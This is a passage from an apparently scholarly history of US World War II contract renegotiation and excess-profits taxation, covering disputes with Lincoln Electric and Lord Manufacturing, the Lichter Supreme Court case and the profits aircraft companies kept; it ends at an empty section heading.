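The company's profit margin is lower than before the war, but it keeps fifteen times its prewar profit. The table cannot show how to calculate the $9 million from the factors, because the departments had no formula for doing so.

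The refund could differ by millions of dollars depending on why the company made the profit, even though the accounts would be the same. If the panel concludes that the company knew the fighters would cost $160,000 each and charged $200,000 anyway, it might allow only the profit that a fixed fee would have paid. If that fee were 5 percent of cost, the company would keep $4 million and refund $16 million.

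The company has another 600 fighters to deliver in 1943, still at $200,000 each, but each now costs only $150,000 to build. The two sides agree to cut the price to $165,000, which saves the government $21 million and gives the company an expected profit of $9 million. If the company then lowers its cost to $145,000 per fighter, its profit rises to $12 million. It can argue next year that it earned the extra $3 million through efficiency, but it cannot be sure of keeping the money.

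In this example, lower prices account for about two-thirds of the total saving, which is close to the War Department's experience in its first year, according to *Time*. Such savings are hard to measure, though. In *Renegotiation*, a 1943 survey of the arguments, Wilson reports the objection that ordinary price revision would have produced many of the same reductions, but he notes that many early contracts had no clause allowing it.

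### Companies that resisted

Northern Pump, a Minneapolis company that supplied the Navy, was one of the first to fight the new law publicly. It met the Navy's price adjustment board in June 1942, according to the legal history *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010). It then reproduced telegrams from the dispute in a pamphlet titled *Dictatorship over United States Industry under Public Law 528*, whose subtitle accused the government of sabotaging production. Newsweek portrayed Hawley, who ran the company, as a rugged individualist who swore at Washington but delivered the goods.

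The Lincoln Electric Company of Cleveland disputed the Navy's renegotiation of its 1942 profits. The company sold welding equipment to shipbuilders and aircraft makers, and its sales had boomed. Its president, James Lincoln, met Navy officials on September 24, 1943, after a year of correspondence. Lincoln told the House Ways and Means Committee that the law allowed five men to ruin any company in the country. The company refused the Navy's settlement in October and later went to court.

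The refund for 1942 was $3.25 million, but wartime taxes were so high that the company would otherwise have kept only about $600,000 of it. Lincoln fought the refund, though his testimony suggests that he cared more about the officials' power than about the money.

### The dispute over discretion

Lincoln had raised the main objection to renegotiation, that officials could decide how much profit a company kept without following a formula. When Senator George Radcliffe asked Marbury whether a contractor could expect to keep 3 percent, 5 percent or 30 percent, Marbury could not give a figure. He admitted that no company could point to a limit on how much the board could ask for. He called the decision a matter of business judgment and said that the businessmen on the boards and those they negotiated with came surprisingly close to agreement.

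Companies said the uncertainty kept them from planning. A General Electric vice-president told the House Naval Affairs Committee that businesses disliked both not knowing what the boards would allow and having to keep their books open for so long. But he did not think a workable formula was possible either. He saw that as an argument against renegotiation, whereas the departments saw it as the reason officials needed discretion.

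Congressmen also objected that the boards did not have to explain their decisions. Representative Wesley Disney described a contractor who had asked the Atlanta office for the facts and reasons behind its demand and learned that they were "secret criteria". Disney said he had never heard of an American court that could not give a reason for its decision.

Patterson replied that if a company had made $60 million and the board thought $30 million was enough, the board could not honestly assign $9.9 million to risk and another exact sum to extra services. It could only estimate what price the government would have agreed to at the start had it known the costs. He added that judges also explain their decisions without putting a dollar value on every finding. This was a good argument against requiring an itemized calculation, but judges do set out the facts and their reasoning, and Patterson did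 not explain why a board could not do the same.

Some members of Congress said that contractors were afraid to complain. One congressman had met 86 people in his district who asked him not to reveal their names in Washington. Maurice Karker, the War Department board's former chairman, denied that there had been any reprisals or threats. Anonymous complaints are hard to test, but they weaken one of the department's best arguments. Patterson said that no case reaching him had ended without an agreement, which he took as a sign that there was no coercion, but companies that feared reprisals would also have agreed.

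Taft worried that the government would be back to cost-plus contracts if an efficient company had to return its extra profit while an inefficient one recovered its costs and a reasonable margin. Marbury answered that the boards allowed larger profits to companies that had cut their own costs. But not every official seems to have followed that policy. One businessman testified that when he credited his profits to efficiency, the negotiating officer told him that efficiency should pay for inefficiency.

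The War Department tried to make settlements more consistent. According to Boyd, its staff reviewed every settlement and could send one back as too harsh or too lenient. Officials from the different boards met every two or three months to discuss problems and work through sample cases. The departments also studied whole industries so that negotiators had a basis for comparing companies. These measures could reduce differences between boards, but they did not help a company predict its refund.

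By the end of July 1943 the departments had reviewed 4,866 cases and found no excessive profits in about 40 percent of them. Wilson found it ironic that companies had been left with an average profit of about 6 percent, the same figure as in Case's amendment. *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* cites a later calculation with a much higher average, 10.8 percent of sales before tax, down from 18.5 percent before renegotiation. Neither average shows whether the boards' judgment was better than a flat rate, because averages don't show the differences between companies.

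### What Congress changed in 1944

In late 1943 the House passed a bill that rewrote the renegotiation law. The Senate Finance Committee's *Data on Renegotiation of Contracts* (1943) summarizes the bill alongside the departments' comments. Its main changes became law on February 25, 1944:

- **Smaller companies:** Congress raised the exemption from $100,000 to $500,000 of war business a year, as the departments had suggested.
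- **Factors:** The law now listed what officials had to consider, including efficiency, volume, prewar earnings, risk, invention and the sources of a company's capital. They could also consider anything else that fairness or the public interest required.
- **One board:** A new War Contracts Price Adjustment Board took charge of renegotiation for all the departments.
- **Reasons:** A company could ask for a written statement of the amount, the facts behind it and the reasons for it.
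- **Appeal:** A company that had not reached an agreement could ask the Tax Court to decide the amount afresh.
- **Deadlines:** Officials generally had one year to begin a case and another year to finish it.

The House also wanted a renegotiation clause in every contract. The departments called this impractical, and the final law, as printed in the U.S. Code (1958), requires the clause only in contracts above $100,000.

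The list of factors gave companies a legal basis for their arguments, but Congress did not assign weights to the factors either. The right to a statement of reasons answered the critics more directly. The departments opposed it, warning that they would have to criticize a company's efficiency and ability in writing, and that the company might then argue more about the criticisms than about the money.

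## Compulsory orders, imposed prices and the courts

Renegotiation recovered profits on work that a company had agreed to do. It could not make a company accept the next order, and it did little at the time of purchase against a sole supplier that named its own price. For these cases the government had stronger powers, which let it order a company to deliver, set the price of future deliveries, and take over the plant. In 1944 it used all three within six months against the Lord Manufacturing Company of Erie, Pennsylvania, which made aircraft parts.

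### What the government could order

Section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916 let the President place compulsory orders only in wartime or when war was imminent. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, which began the peacetime draft, gave the War and Navy Departments a similar power without that condition.

A compulsory order listed the goods, made delivery obligatory and promised fair and just compensation. The two sides did not have to agree on a price first. The department could set one later, and a company that thought it too low could sue for the difference. According to Chief Judge Jones in *Lord Mfg. Co. v. United States* (1949), a company that refused to deliver could lose its plant, and its responsible officials faced severe personal punishment.

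The government also had a milder power. Under the wartime priorities law, as printed in the U.S. Code, the President could require a company to accept a defense order and fill it before its other orders. Anyone who willfully disobeyed risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. If the company delivered late to a civilian customer as a result, it owed that customer no damages, even if a court later found the government's order invalid. The law had no rule for setting the price of a defense order.

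If the Navy could not get a contract, a law of December 1942 also let it build the plant it needed and run it with government staff or through someone else.

### How often officials used compulsion

The Navy appears to have rarely used section 9. Its order to Lord in April 1944, more than three and a half years after Congress passed the law, was Compulsory Order No. 2. If the Navy numbered its orders in sequence, it had issued only one before. These numbers do not cover the Army's orders.

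In the First World War the Emergency Fleet Corporation, which had its own powers, requisitioned ships still under construction. It bargained with Bethlehem, although it could have imposed a price. These examples show that officials chose when to use compulsion, but they do not show how often officials placed orders under the 1916 act.

It is harder to tell whether the power affected bargaining when officials didn't use it. In its dispute with the armor makers, the Navy had no such power and could only threaten to make its own armor. In 1900 Congress provided $4 million for a factory in case the Navy could not get satisfactory contracts, according to Hensel and McClung. The Navy never built it. The companies came back, but they may have done so because Congress dropped the price limit in the same law rather than because of the threat.

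The events of 1940 suggest that the power to compel companies was not enough either. Congress authorized compulsory orders in September, while aircraft companies were resisting the profit cap, but still suspended the cap for most of them in October.

The best evidence comes from renegotiation. By June 30, 1947, officials had found excessive profits in 30,498 cases, according to figures the government gave the U.S. Supreme Court. They settled 28,889 by agreement and imposed a refund in the other 1,609, or about 5 percent. Under Secretary of War Patterson swore that renegotiation would have achieved far less without the power to impose refunds.

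Patterson was defending the law in court, and companies had another reason to settle. They received credit for the tax on the profits they gave up. These credits reduced the total recovery from about $10.4 billion to $3.1 billion, so on average companies lost about 30 cents for each dollar they refunded. Imposed refunds averaged about $557,000 before tax credits, compared with $330,000 for agreed ones, so companies may have fought harder when more money was at stake.

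### Lord Manufacturing and its prices

Lord made rubber-and-metal mountings that protected engines and flight instruments from vibration. H. C. Lord began experimenting in about 1919 and made little or no profit until the mid-1930s. He estimated that he and his associate had spent at least $275,000 on the business in those years. The company's profit before tax and renegotiation rose from $36,000 in 1936 to more than $9 million in the first ten months of 1944. By then it had competitors, but it still supplied about 60 percent of the mountings the services used and was the only source for many of them.

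From 1942 the Army's buyers at Wright Field asked companies with large fixed-price contracts to show their costs. The buyers usually allowed a profit of 6 to 10 percent, and up to 12 percent where the risk was greater. Lord refused, and its president argued that the company held patents and could charge whatever the market would bear. The Army's cost analysts recommended against buying at Lord's prices, but the purchasing officers bought anyway because aircraft already in service needed the spare parts.

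Renegotiation did not solve the problem. In January 1944 Patterson found that $5.2 million of Lord's 1942 profits was excessive, but the company took the case to the Tax Court and meanwhile kept its prices. In March the Army, hoping to avoid a compulsory order, offered to accept Lord's cost estimate and add a 15 percent profit, but the two sides did not agree.

The Navy issued its order on April 27, and the Army followed with one dated May 6 for 61 items. The Army's covering letter invited Lord to propose a voluntary agreement at any time, so the order was also a way to restart the bargaining. The Navy examined Lord's books and found that the company's quoted prices would bring profits of 59 to 147 percent on the items the Navy had ordered, and it set prices that allowed a profit of 10 percent.

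The departments went on negotiating through the summer. In July they proposed that Lord cut its prices by 32 percent until both sides could establish its costs. According to their September audit, Lord's prices gave it an average profit of about 73 percent on cost, so the proposed cut would have left it about 18 percent. One of the company's owners, Thomas Lord, agreed that this was fair, but he could not persuade the other officials. The company wanted exemption from renegotiation and approval of more certificates letting it write off new plant quickly for tax. It told the departments that it had received about $1.8 million of these certificates, but they found the total was $3.7 million.

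### The 1944 repricing law

In the February 1944 act that rewrote renegotiation, Congress had also let the departments set prices for future deliveries when a company would not agree to fair and reasonable ones. This power covered subcontractors too, so the departments could lower the price of a part that an aircraft company bought from Lord, even though the government was not a party to that sale.

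The departments used the law on Lord in these steps:

1. **Demand:** On August 30 each department sent a letter requiring Lord to negotiate. It warned that they would treat a refusal to negotiate as a refusal of fair prices.
2. **Audit:** From September 1 they examined the cost of 655 items, practically everything the company was making.
3. **Last meeting:** On September 18 they met the company in Erie. Lord's spokesman accepted the audit as accurate but would not agree on prices.
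4. **Order:** On September 23 the Secretaries of War and the Navy signed Joint Repricing Order No. 1, which took effect on October 2.

The order excluded goods already covered by the two compulsory orders. The departments set the new prices by adding a 10 percent profit to each item's estimated cost. They also put inspectors in Lord's plant to track cost changes and hear requests for corrections.

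This was quicker than renegotiation because the government did not have to pay the high price first. Lord had about $16 million of unfilled orders. At a profit of 73 percent on cost, those orders would cost about $9.2 million to fill. Limiting the profit to 10 percent would lower the price to about $10.2 million, saving about $5.8 million. Renegotiation might have recovered a similar amount later.

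Lord could not legally charge more, so on October 3 it told customers that it would accept only firm orders with full payment in advance. Some customers refused, and deliveries fell sharply that month. The repricing order had forbidden any change in terms that would increase Lord's return. In *Executive Order 9493* (Roosevelt, 1944), the President found that the company had willfully refused to supply parts at the set prices, and directed the Navy to take over the plant, which it did on October 25.

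The President cited both the repricing law and section 9 as authority. The Navy could run the plant itself or appoint someone else to do so, hire staff and use the company's rights under its contracts. It had to return the plant once satisfied that it would operate "in a manner consistent with the effective prosecution of the war". The following August, Lord was in court in *Lord Mfg. Co. v. Collisson*, seeking an injunction to stop the transfer or seizure of more of its property, according to Gibson (1945).

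### What Lord was owed

A company could contest an imposed price by delivering the goods, taking the government's payment and suing for the rest. Lord brought such suits in the Court of Claims, the federal court that heard claims for money against the government. The suits covered deliveries up to the day of the seizure under the compulsory orders, the repricing order and two Navy contracts.

| | At Lord's prices | At the government's prices |
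|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,491,584 | $979,050 |
| Agreed cost | $885,955 | $885,955 |
| Profit | $605,629 | $93,095 |
| Profit on cost | 68 percent | 10.5 percent |

Lord argued that the orders had taken its property, so the Fifth Amendment entitled it to just compensation, measured by its list prices. The government replied that it had taken nothing and owed only a reasonable price, and that a company with such a large volume should accept a lower rate of return.

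Jones was inclined to call the orders a taking, because the penalties for refusal left the company no real choice. But he thought the label made little difference. The Constitution requires just compensation, and market value is a good measure of that only in a free market. The government controlled all the rubber, Lord held patents, and many parts had no other supplier. In 1949 the court held that cost plus 10.5 percent was just compensation.

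The court did not accept the government's argument about volume. Jones saw no good reason to give a large business a lower percentage than a small one, except that owners of small firms sometimes take low salaries. The renegotiation boards had taken the opposite view throughout the war.

One weakness in the decision is that the court relied on nearly all other contractors' acceptance of the government's pricing formula. Those contractors knew that the government could impose a price, so their consent is imperfect evidence that the price was fair. The conduct of Lord's competitors is better evidence, since they had cut their prices as their volume grew and were willing to work for 10 percent above cost.

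Lord would have made more by settling. Based on the costs in the lawsuit, the 15 percent profit it turned down would have been about $133,000, or $40,000 more than it received. The imposed prices did not end renegotiation. According to Prettyman in *Lord Mfg. Co. v. Stimson*, the government also sought refunds for 1942, 1943 and 1944 and proposed to deduct them from what it owed the company.

### Spaulding v. Douglas Aircraft

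Most court challenges to the government's power over profits concerned renegotiation. One came from Manlove & Spaulding, a small partnership that sold fittings and parts to Douglas Aircraft. In 1942 it made $211,000 on sales of about $405,000, a profit of 52 percent before partners' salaries. Patterson judged $110,000 of this excessive. That left the partners about $100,000, still a third of their reduced sales. The War Department then told Douglas to withhold $27,580.80 that it owed them for parts delivered in 1944, and the partners sued Douglas for the money.

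None of the partners' 1942 contracts exceeded $8,000, so none had to include a renegotiation clause. Douglas argued that they had agreed to renegotiation anyway in a November 1942 letter. The appeals court disagreed because the letter covered only orders in which the law required the clause. The partners could therefore argue that the law was unconstitutional.

The partners lost in March 1946. In *Spaulding v. Douglas Aircraft Co*, Denman (1946) compared a wartime supplier to a power company or a railroad, whose rates public officials already regulated. He reasoned that if those officials could work out a reasonable return without a fixed percentage, so could the War Department. Denman also held that it did not matter that the partners had sold to Douglas, since the government paid for the parts in the end.

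The comparison with utilities supports regulating profits in general, but it fits a parts maker less well. A power company usually has a protected territory and expects regulation when it builds its plant. Manlove & Spaulding had no protected market, and its contracts had no clause warning of regulation. Its best protection was the new right to have the Tax Court decide the amount afresh. The partners had 90 days from February 25, 1944, to apply, but they did not, and in August they sued Douglas instead.

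### Lichter v. United States

The Supreme Court settled the constitutional question in 1948, when it decided three cases together as *Lichter v. United States*. All three companies were subcontractors. The table gives the sums, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Company | Work | Excessive profit | Tax credit | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Fireproofing, Cincinnati (the Lichters) | Construction, 1942 | $70,000 | $42,981 | $27,019 |
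| General Products, Los Angeles | Precision parts and tools, 1943 | $628,373 | $514,664 | $113,709 |
| Alexander Wool Combing, Lowell | Wool combing, mid-1941 to mid-1943 | $67,500 | $51,617 | $15,883 |

The Lichters had the most sympathetic case. They had nine subcontracts worth a total of about $710,000, which they said they had won through competitive bidding. None of the subcontracts had a renegotiation clause, and the Lichters had signed four of them before the law existed. General Products complained that the order against it gave no findings and rested on undisclosed data. Alexander combed wool for private companies and knew that some of the wool would go into government orders, but did not know where the rest was going.

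**The war power.** Justice Harold Burton, writing for the Court, relied on Congress's power to raise and support armies. He reasoned that if Congress could draft soldiers, it could also impose the much smaller burden of limiting what their suppliers earned. Renegotiation had also let Congress avoid taking over the factories and drafting their workers. Though the comparison with soldiers supports a broad power, it does not show what the government owes a company, because the Constitution requires just compensation for property but not for drafted service.

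The companies argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to officials by leaving excessive profits undefined in the first version of the law. The definition Congress added in October 1942 was circular, covering any part of a price "found as a result of renegotiation to represent excessive profits". Burton answered that the law's purpose and background gave the words enough meaning. Courts had accepted equally general terms elsewhere, such as "just and reasonable" rates for natural gas, and the Constitution forbids "excessive" bail without naming a sum. Congress had also seen the War Department's list of factors before the October amendment and had not changed it.

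This last point is weaker for the first months, because the War Department did not issue its list until August 10, 1942. Burton held that the original wording was enough even without the list. Justice Robert Jackson dissented in the Lichter and Alexander cases but accepted the result for General Products, whose profits fell under the 1944 law, which listed the factors. He gave no reasons, but his votes are consistent with doubts about the earlier standard.

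The Court let the government recover profits on four contracts the Lichters had signed before the law passed on April 28, 1942, because those contracts had not been fully paid by then. Burton saw no difference between a war contract signed before that date and one signed after it. He did not decide whether Congress could have recovered profits on contracts that were already fully paid, because the law did not cover them.

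**The claim of a taking.** Burton compared the refund to a maximum price or an excess-profits tax. In 1924 the Court had upheld a similar law that recaptured part of the railroads' excess earnings. The government had not taken over anyone's plant or goods, so it owed the companies no compensation for the profits it recovered.

The companies also wanted the Court to decide whether the law covered their contracts and whether the amounts were right. It refused because none of them had gone to the Tax Court in time, so it never ruled on whether competitive bidding should have exempted the Lichters or whether wool combing counted as war work. Burton acknowledged that the procedure was "capable of gross abuse", which made the right to a fresh decision more important, but a company had only 90 days to use that right.

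### Price, work and property

The courts treated the government's powers differently according to what it took from the company:

| Power | What the company was owed | How the courts treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering profit afterward | Nothing for the excessive part, apart from tax credit | Similar to price control or a tax |
| Setting the price of future deliveries | A fair and reasonable price | Possibly a taking; 10.5 percent on cost was enough |
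| Ordering a company to deliver | Fair and just compensation | Possibly a taking; 10.5 percent on cost was enough |
| Requisitioning property | Just compensation for the owner's loss | A taking |

Requisition required the most detailed valuation. In a case about unfinished ships that the Emergency Fleet Corporation had requisitioned, the U.S. Supreme Court listed what a judge should consider, including the ships' value when the government took them, their probable value on delivery, the contract price, and the payments still due. The judge also had to allow for the chance that government control of materials would have delayed the ships anyway, and could not set the amount from replacement cost alone.

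Lowering a price is easiest to distinguish from taking property when a company can refuse the next order, since that gives it some protection against a low price. A government that can both lower the price and compel delivery comes close to requisitioning goods at a price it chooses. This problem did not arise in *Lichter*, because the three companies had taken on their work voluntarily. It did arise in the Lord case, but the court did not have to settle it once it found the price fair.

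The repricing law expired on December 31, 1945. In April 1947, President Truman withdrew the civilian Temporary Controls Administrator's authority to place compulsory orders under the 1916 act, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the President requisition property only after exhausting other means of getting it on fair and reasonable terms.

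## What aircraft companies kept after renegotiation and tax

A renegotiation refund usually cost a company much less than the amount the board announced, because the company would have paid most of that money in tax anyway. The profit an aircraft company kept therefore depended on both the refund and the excess-profits tax. In 1944 the manufacturers argued that the two together threatened their survival.

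### How the excess-profits tax worked

On July 1, 1940, President Roosevelt asked Congress for a steeply graduated tax on excess profits. According to Tax Notes (2022), Congress tried to satisfy him while appeasing business, and let companies choose whether to measure normal profit by their past earnings or by a set return on their invested capital.

A company that chose past earnings could count 95 percent of its 1936 to 1939 average as normal profit. One that chose invested capital could at first count 8 percent of that capital. The House had wanted companies using invested capital to also calculate their capital and profits for each prewar year. The Senate Finance Committee's *The Second Revenue Bill of 1940* (1940) dropped that requirement, so they had to establish their capital only for the year being taxed. Congress later reduced the percentage for larger amounts of capital. The Tax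 Foundation's scale starts at 8 percent on the first $5 million and falls to 5 percent above $10 million.

The tax applied to the income left after subtracting the normal profit and a small exemption, which the U.S. Congress' *Excess Profits Tax Act of 1940* (1940) set at $5,000 and Congress later raised to $10,000. The rates, which WordDisk's *Excess profits tax* lists by year, rose quickly:

| Year | Rate on excess profit | Rate after the postwar refund |
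|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 25 to 50 percent | – |
| 1941 | 35 to 60 percent | – |
| 1942 | 90 percent | 81 percent |
| 1943 | 95 percent | 85.5 percent |

The last column allows for the tenth of the tax that the government promised to return after the war. Congress repealed the tax effective January 1, 1946.

Carl Shoup, a Columbia University economist who had worked for the Treasury, thought Congress meant to tax only the profits that the war had caused. A company that had made very high profits before 1940 could go on making them without paying the excess profits tax. In *The Concept of Excess Profits Under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42*, Shoup cites early figures from 1941 tax returns showing that about as many companies used the past-earnings method as used the other. The companies that used past earnings had a total income of $7.0 billion, against $3.4 billion for the rest.

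### Why low prewar earnings hurt aircraft companies

The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America complained that the tax hit its members exceptionally hard because they had earned so little from 1936 to 1939. American factories built 1,800 military planes in 1938 and almost 86,000 in 1943, so a company's average prewar earnings came from a very different business than its wartime one.

Invested capital was not much help either, because the companies' own capital had grown little since 1939. A company with $5 million of capital could count $400,000 as normal profit, whether it built 100 planes a year or 10,000.

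The law made some allowance for growth. Suppose an aircraft company earned $200,000 in 1936, $300,000 in 1937, $500,000 in 1938 and $800,000 in 1939, an average of $450,000. Under an alternative formula for growing companies, it took the average of the last two years, $650,000, and added half the difference between that and the $250,000 average of the first two. This came to $850,000, but the result was capped at the earnings of the best single year, so the company used $800,000. On the early 1941 returns, 52 percent of the companies that used past earnings chose this formula.

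In 1942 Congress went further and let companies ask for a hypothetical figure, based on what they could have earned before the war in more normal circumstances. In one official example, a mining company that began a new mine in 1939 and finished it in November 1941 could count the mine as though it had already been part of the business. An aircraft company that had started a new factory before 1940 could presumably have made a similar claim.

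Shoup doubted that officials could do this consistently. They would have to imagine a company's new factory and managers operating in the markets of 1936, and perhaps guess how its competitors would have responded. He thought companies should accept some unfairness in exchange for simpler rules, but only if the tax rate was well below 100 percent, because at 90 percent a badly measured normal profit could ruin a company.

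The chamber was right that low prewar earnings raised its members' taxes. That alone does not make the tax unfair, since Congress wanted to tax the increase in profits that came from the war, and few industries had grown so much because of the war. The better objection is that if two companies made the same profit on the same war work, the one that had been more profitable in peacetime would keep more.

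### From a gross refund to a net one

A company did not have to pay tax on profits it had given back. If it had already paid the tax, the government credited it against the refund the company owed. According to the Senate Finance Committee record, the price adjustment boards were already following this practice in September 1942, when the departments asked Congress to write the excess-profits tax credit into the renegotiation law.

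The credit explains why Lincoln Electric's $3.25 million refund for 1942 cost it so little. At a tax rate of 81 percent, the company would have kept only $617,500 of that sum, close to the net cost of about $600,000 that *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* reports.

As tax rates rose, refunding excessive profits cost companies less. Alexander Wool Combing, one of the companies in the Supreme Court case *Lichter v. United States* (1948), owed about 33 cents on each dollar of excessive profit, after the tax credit, for the year that ended in June 1942, and about 19 cents for the following year.

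The table follows a hypothetical aircraft company from sales to retained profit. In 1942 the company sells $100 million of aircraft that cost $91 million to build, and the board asks it to refund $3 million. It earned an average of $2 million a year before the war, so its normal profit is $1.9 million. The last column shows the result for a company with the same war business that had earned $5 million a year before the war. The table assumes an ordinary income tax of 40 percent on the normal profit and an excess-profits tax of 81 percent on the rest, and ignores the small exemption.

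| Millions of dollars | Aircraft company, no refund | Aircraft company, with refund | Company with higher prewar earnings, with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales after any refund | 100.00 | 97.00 | 97.00 |
| Cost | 91.00 | 91.00 | 91.00 |
| Profit before tax | 9.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Normal profit | 1.90 | 1.90 | 4.75 |
| Excess profit | 7.10 | 4.10 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary income tax | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
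| Excess-profits tax | 5.75 | 3.32 | 1.01 |
| Profit kept | 2.49 | 1.92 | 3.09 |
| Profit kept as a share of sales | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The refund lowers the aircraft company's profit before tax by a third but costs the owners only $570,000, much less than tax costs them. The company with higher prewar earnings keeps 61 percent more than the aircraft company, although both have the same costs and make the same refund.

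About $370,000 of the aircraft company's $1.92 million is the postwar tax refund, so the company has roughly $1.55 million to use during the war. If its owners have $10 million invested, the $1.92 million is a 19 percent return on their capital but only 2 percent of sales.

### How much the government recovered

*The United States Renegotiation Board* (Smith 1969) summarizes the totals from the War Contracts Price Adjustment Board's 1951 final report. Renegotiation boards recovered about $11 billion on $223 billion of sales, or about $4 billion after tax credits. Running the program cost the government about $41 million, or about 1 percent of the net recovery, not counting what companies spent on their own lawyers and accountants.

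The net figure is less certain than the gross one. The government gave the Supreme Court totals through June 1947 of $10.4 billion gross and $3.1 billion net. Later cases and rounding may explain why other totals differ, but the difference matters in judging the program because the net figure is closer to what the Treasury gained from refunds beyond what it would have collected in tax.

In 1949 the economist John Perry Miller calculated that average profit fell from 18.5 to 10.8 percent of sales. If his figures cover every company reviewed, they are hard to reconcile with these totals. The $11 billion recovered is only 4.9 percent of $223 billion, too little to lower the margin on all those sales by nearly 8 points. Miller's averages may cover only companies that had to make a refund, or they may give small companies the same weight as large ones. Either way, they do not show the typical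 margin on a dollar of war sales.

Refunds were only part of the saving. Time reported that the War Department board saved $1.87 billion on $18.5 billion of contracts in its first year, mostly through lower prices on future deliveries. The final report gave no total for voluntary refunds and price reductions, though the board believed the amount was substantial. The board also believed that the prospect of a review had led companies to quote prices closer to cost from the start. That is plausible, but the board was judging its own work and could not measure the effect.

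Marbury and Bowie objected to treating renegotiation as simply a more flexible way to recapture profits, because they thought it served a different purpose from taxation. The price reductions support this view, because if the Army pays $165,000 for a fighter instead of $200,000, it can spend the other $35,000 on something else. If it pays the full price and the Treasury taxes the profit, the money returns to the government but not to the Army's budget.

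### What Boeing and the others kept

The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America gave these figures for the profits that companies retained in 1942, as a share of sales:

| Company | Profit retained |
|---|---|
| Boeing | about 2% |
| Grumman | 2.4% |
| United Aircraft | 3.3% |
| General Motors | 8.3% |
| du Pont | 13.8% |

The chamber said that Boeing's figure was calculated after taxes and renegotiation. It presumably calculated the others the same way, but did not say so for General Motors and du Pont. In an accompanying chart, aviation had the lowest profit after renegotiation of any industry shown.

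The gap does not prove that the boards treated aircraft companies harshly. The companies' low prewar earnings raised their taxes, which the boards did not control. Aircraft companies also did much of their work in government factories, so they had less of their own money to earn a return on. A chemical company that owns its plant needs to keep a larger share of each sale to pay for it.

The chamber gave no returns on capital, which would have been the fairer comparison, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the capital. Eleven large aircraft companies were responsible for $2.93 billion of assets, and the chamber warned that an 8 percent fall in their value would wipe out the stockholders' equity. That implies capital of about $235 million, or an average of $21 million per company. To earn 10 percent on that capital, the companies together needed to keep $23.5 million a year. At 2.5 percent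 of sales, that required sales of $940 million, or four times their capital.

Their sales were probably well above that. The chamber valued the industry's output at more than $11 billion in 1943, and these companies had built over three-quarters of American warplanes the year before. These numbers cannot give a reliable rate of return, because the value of complete aircraft is a poor guide to what each company was paid, but they show why a margin of 2 or 3 percent could still be a good return on the owners' money.

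### The industry's case in 1944

The chamber's submission was advocacy, but several of its facts still deserve attention. The chamber wanted the War Contracts Price Adjustment Board to let aircraft companies keep more of their 1943 profits, and it suggested wording for a regulation that would allow extra profit for industries that needed constant research.

The chamber stressed that the average company had only $1.09 of current assets for each dollar it owed within a year. But those debts included money the government had advanced to pay for the work, and such advances lower the ratio without making a company poorer. Suppose a company has $20 million of current assets and $10 million of short-term debts, or $2 for each dollar owed. The government then advances it $90 million, which it spends on materials. It now has $110 million of current assets and $100 million of short-term debts, or $1.10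 for each dollar owed. Its working capital, the difference between the two, is still $10 million.

The company is nevertheless more exposed. Before the advance, its current assets would have had to lose half their value to use up the $10 million. Now a 9 percent loss would be enough, if the company had to bear the loss itself.

Much of the dispute is about who would bear the losses. The chamber warned that a fall of 11.6 percent in the value of inventory would wipe out the eleven companies' working capital. But its inventory figure included government-owned stock in the companies' care. The government would normally bear any loss in the value of that stock, though a company might have to pay for items it could not find.

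That was a real danger because the companies kept poor records. According to a Harvard study that the chamber quoted, few of the largest makers counted their stock at the end of the year, since a full count would have slowed production. Designs changed often, and parts for older versions piled up.

At the end of 1942 the typical company owed the government $49.5 million and had $29.3 million in cash and marketable securities. The chamber presented the $20 million shortfall as a sign of weakness, but if the debt was for taxes and renegotiation, as the chamber wrote, it also shows how profitable the work had been. A company that owes $49.5 million in taxes and refunds must have earned at least that much before paying them, which is more than twice the average owners' capital. This conclusion is weaker if the debt also included government advances, which the chamber's chart does not rule out.

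When the war ended, the government would cancel its contracts, leaving companies with workers to pay and parts that nobody else wanted. Companies would also have to meet billions of dollars in commitments to subcontractors, whether or not the government repaid them. The chamber argued that even a few days of unpaid operating costs would be a serious loss, but it did not estimate how much the government was likely to refuse to repay.

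The chamber expected the war to leave about 14,000 transport planes by the end of 1944, including enough four-engined C-54s to supply the postwar market for at least five years. Factories were building as many DC-3s each month as all the airlines of North and South America had used in 1941. Developing a new large transport would cost about $15 million, most of the average company's capital.

This was the strongest part of the case, because the companies' wartime success was reducing their future sales. They had made a similar argument before renegotiation existed. In October 1941 the general manager of Beech Aircraft wrote to Senator Harry Truman to oppose a proposed profit cap of 7 percent of cost, warning that the industry could not survive the move to peace on such margins.

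The government could have helped companies through the likely fall in demand without allowing higher profits on wartime contracts, by paying for research directly after the war or repaying specific closing costs. The chamber said the industry did not want to depend on the government in peacetime and expected Congress to cut military spending. Higher wartime profits would have given the companies money they controlled, but the proposed wording did not require them to spend it on research.

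The chamber's argument about design was better supported. Boeing had developed the B-17 with its own money. The prototype crashed in October 1935 because someone had forgotten to unlock the controls, and Boeing had to start again. If profit were measured only against plant and equipment, a company would get little credit for taking that kind of risk.

### Whether profit control slowed production

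American factories built 19,290 military planes in 1941, 47,873 in 1942 and 85,946 in 1943. Over those years Congress introduced contract renegotiation and raised the excess-profits tax to 90 percent. These limits on profit did not prevent a large increase in production, but production might have grown faster without them.

One reason to doubt that renegotiation did much harm is that the main investments came first. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits much of the program's success to the expansion of industrial capacity in 1940 and 1941, before renegotiation began. The government had also paid for most of the new plant. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, describe government funding as a general wartime policy that officials used where expected profits were not enough to make companies build factories.

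Aircraft companies ran factories at full speed for small margins during the war, but the government had funded those factories. The wartime record is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would have built the factories themselves on those terms. The refusals of 1940 suggest that many would not have.

By 1942 companies also had fewer alternatives than in 1940, when they could protect themselves by refusing to sign contracts. The government had banned the production of some civilian goods and reserved scarce materials for military work. An aircraft company unhappy with its profit could not easily return to making civilian planes, and the government could compel it to accept orders.

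### Whether profit control weakened cost-cutting

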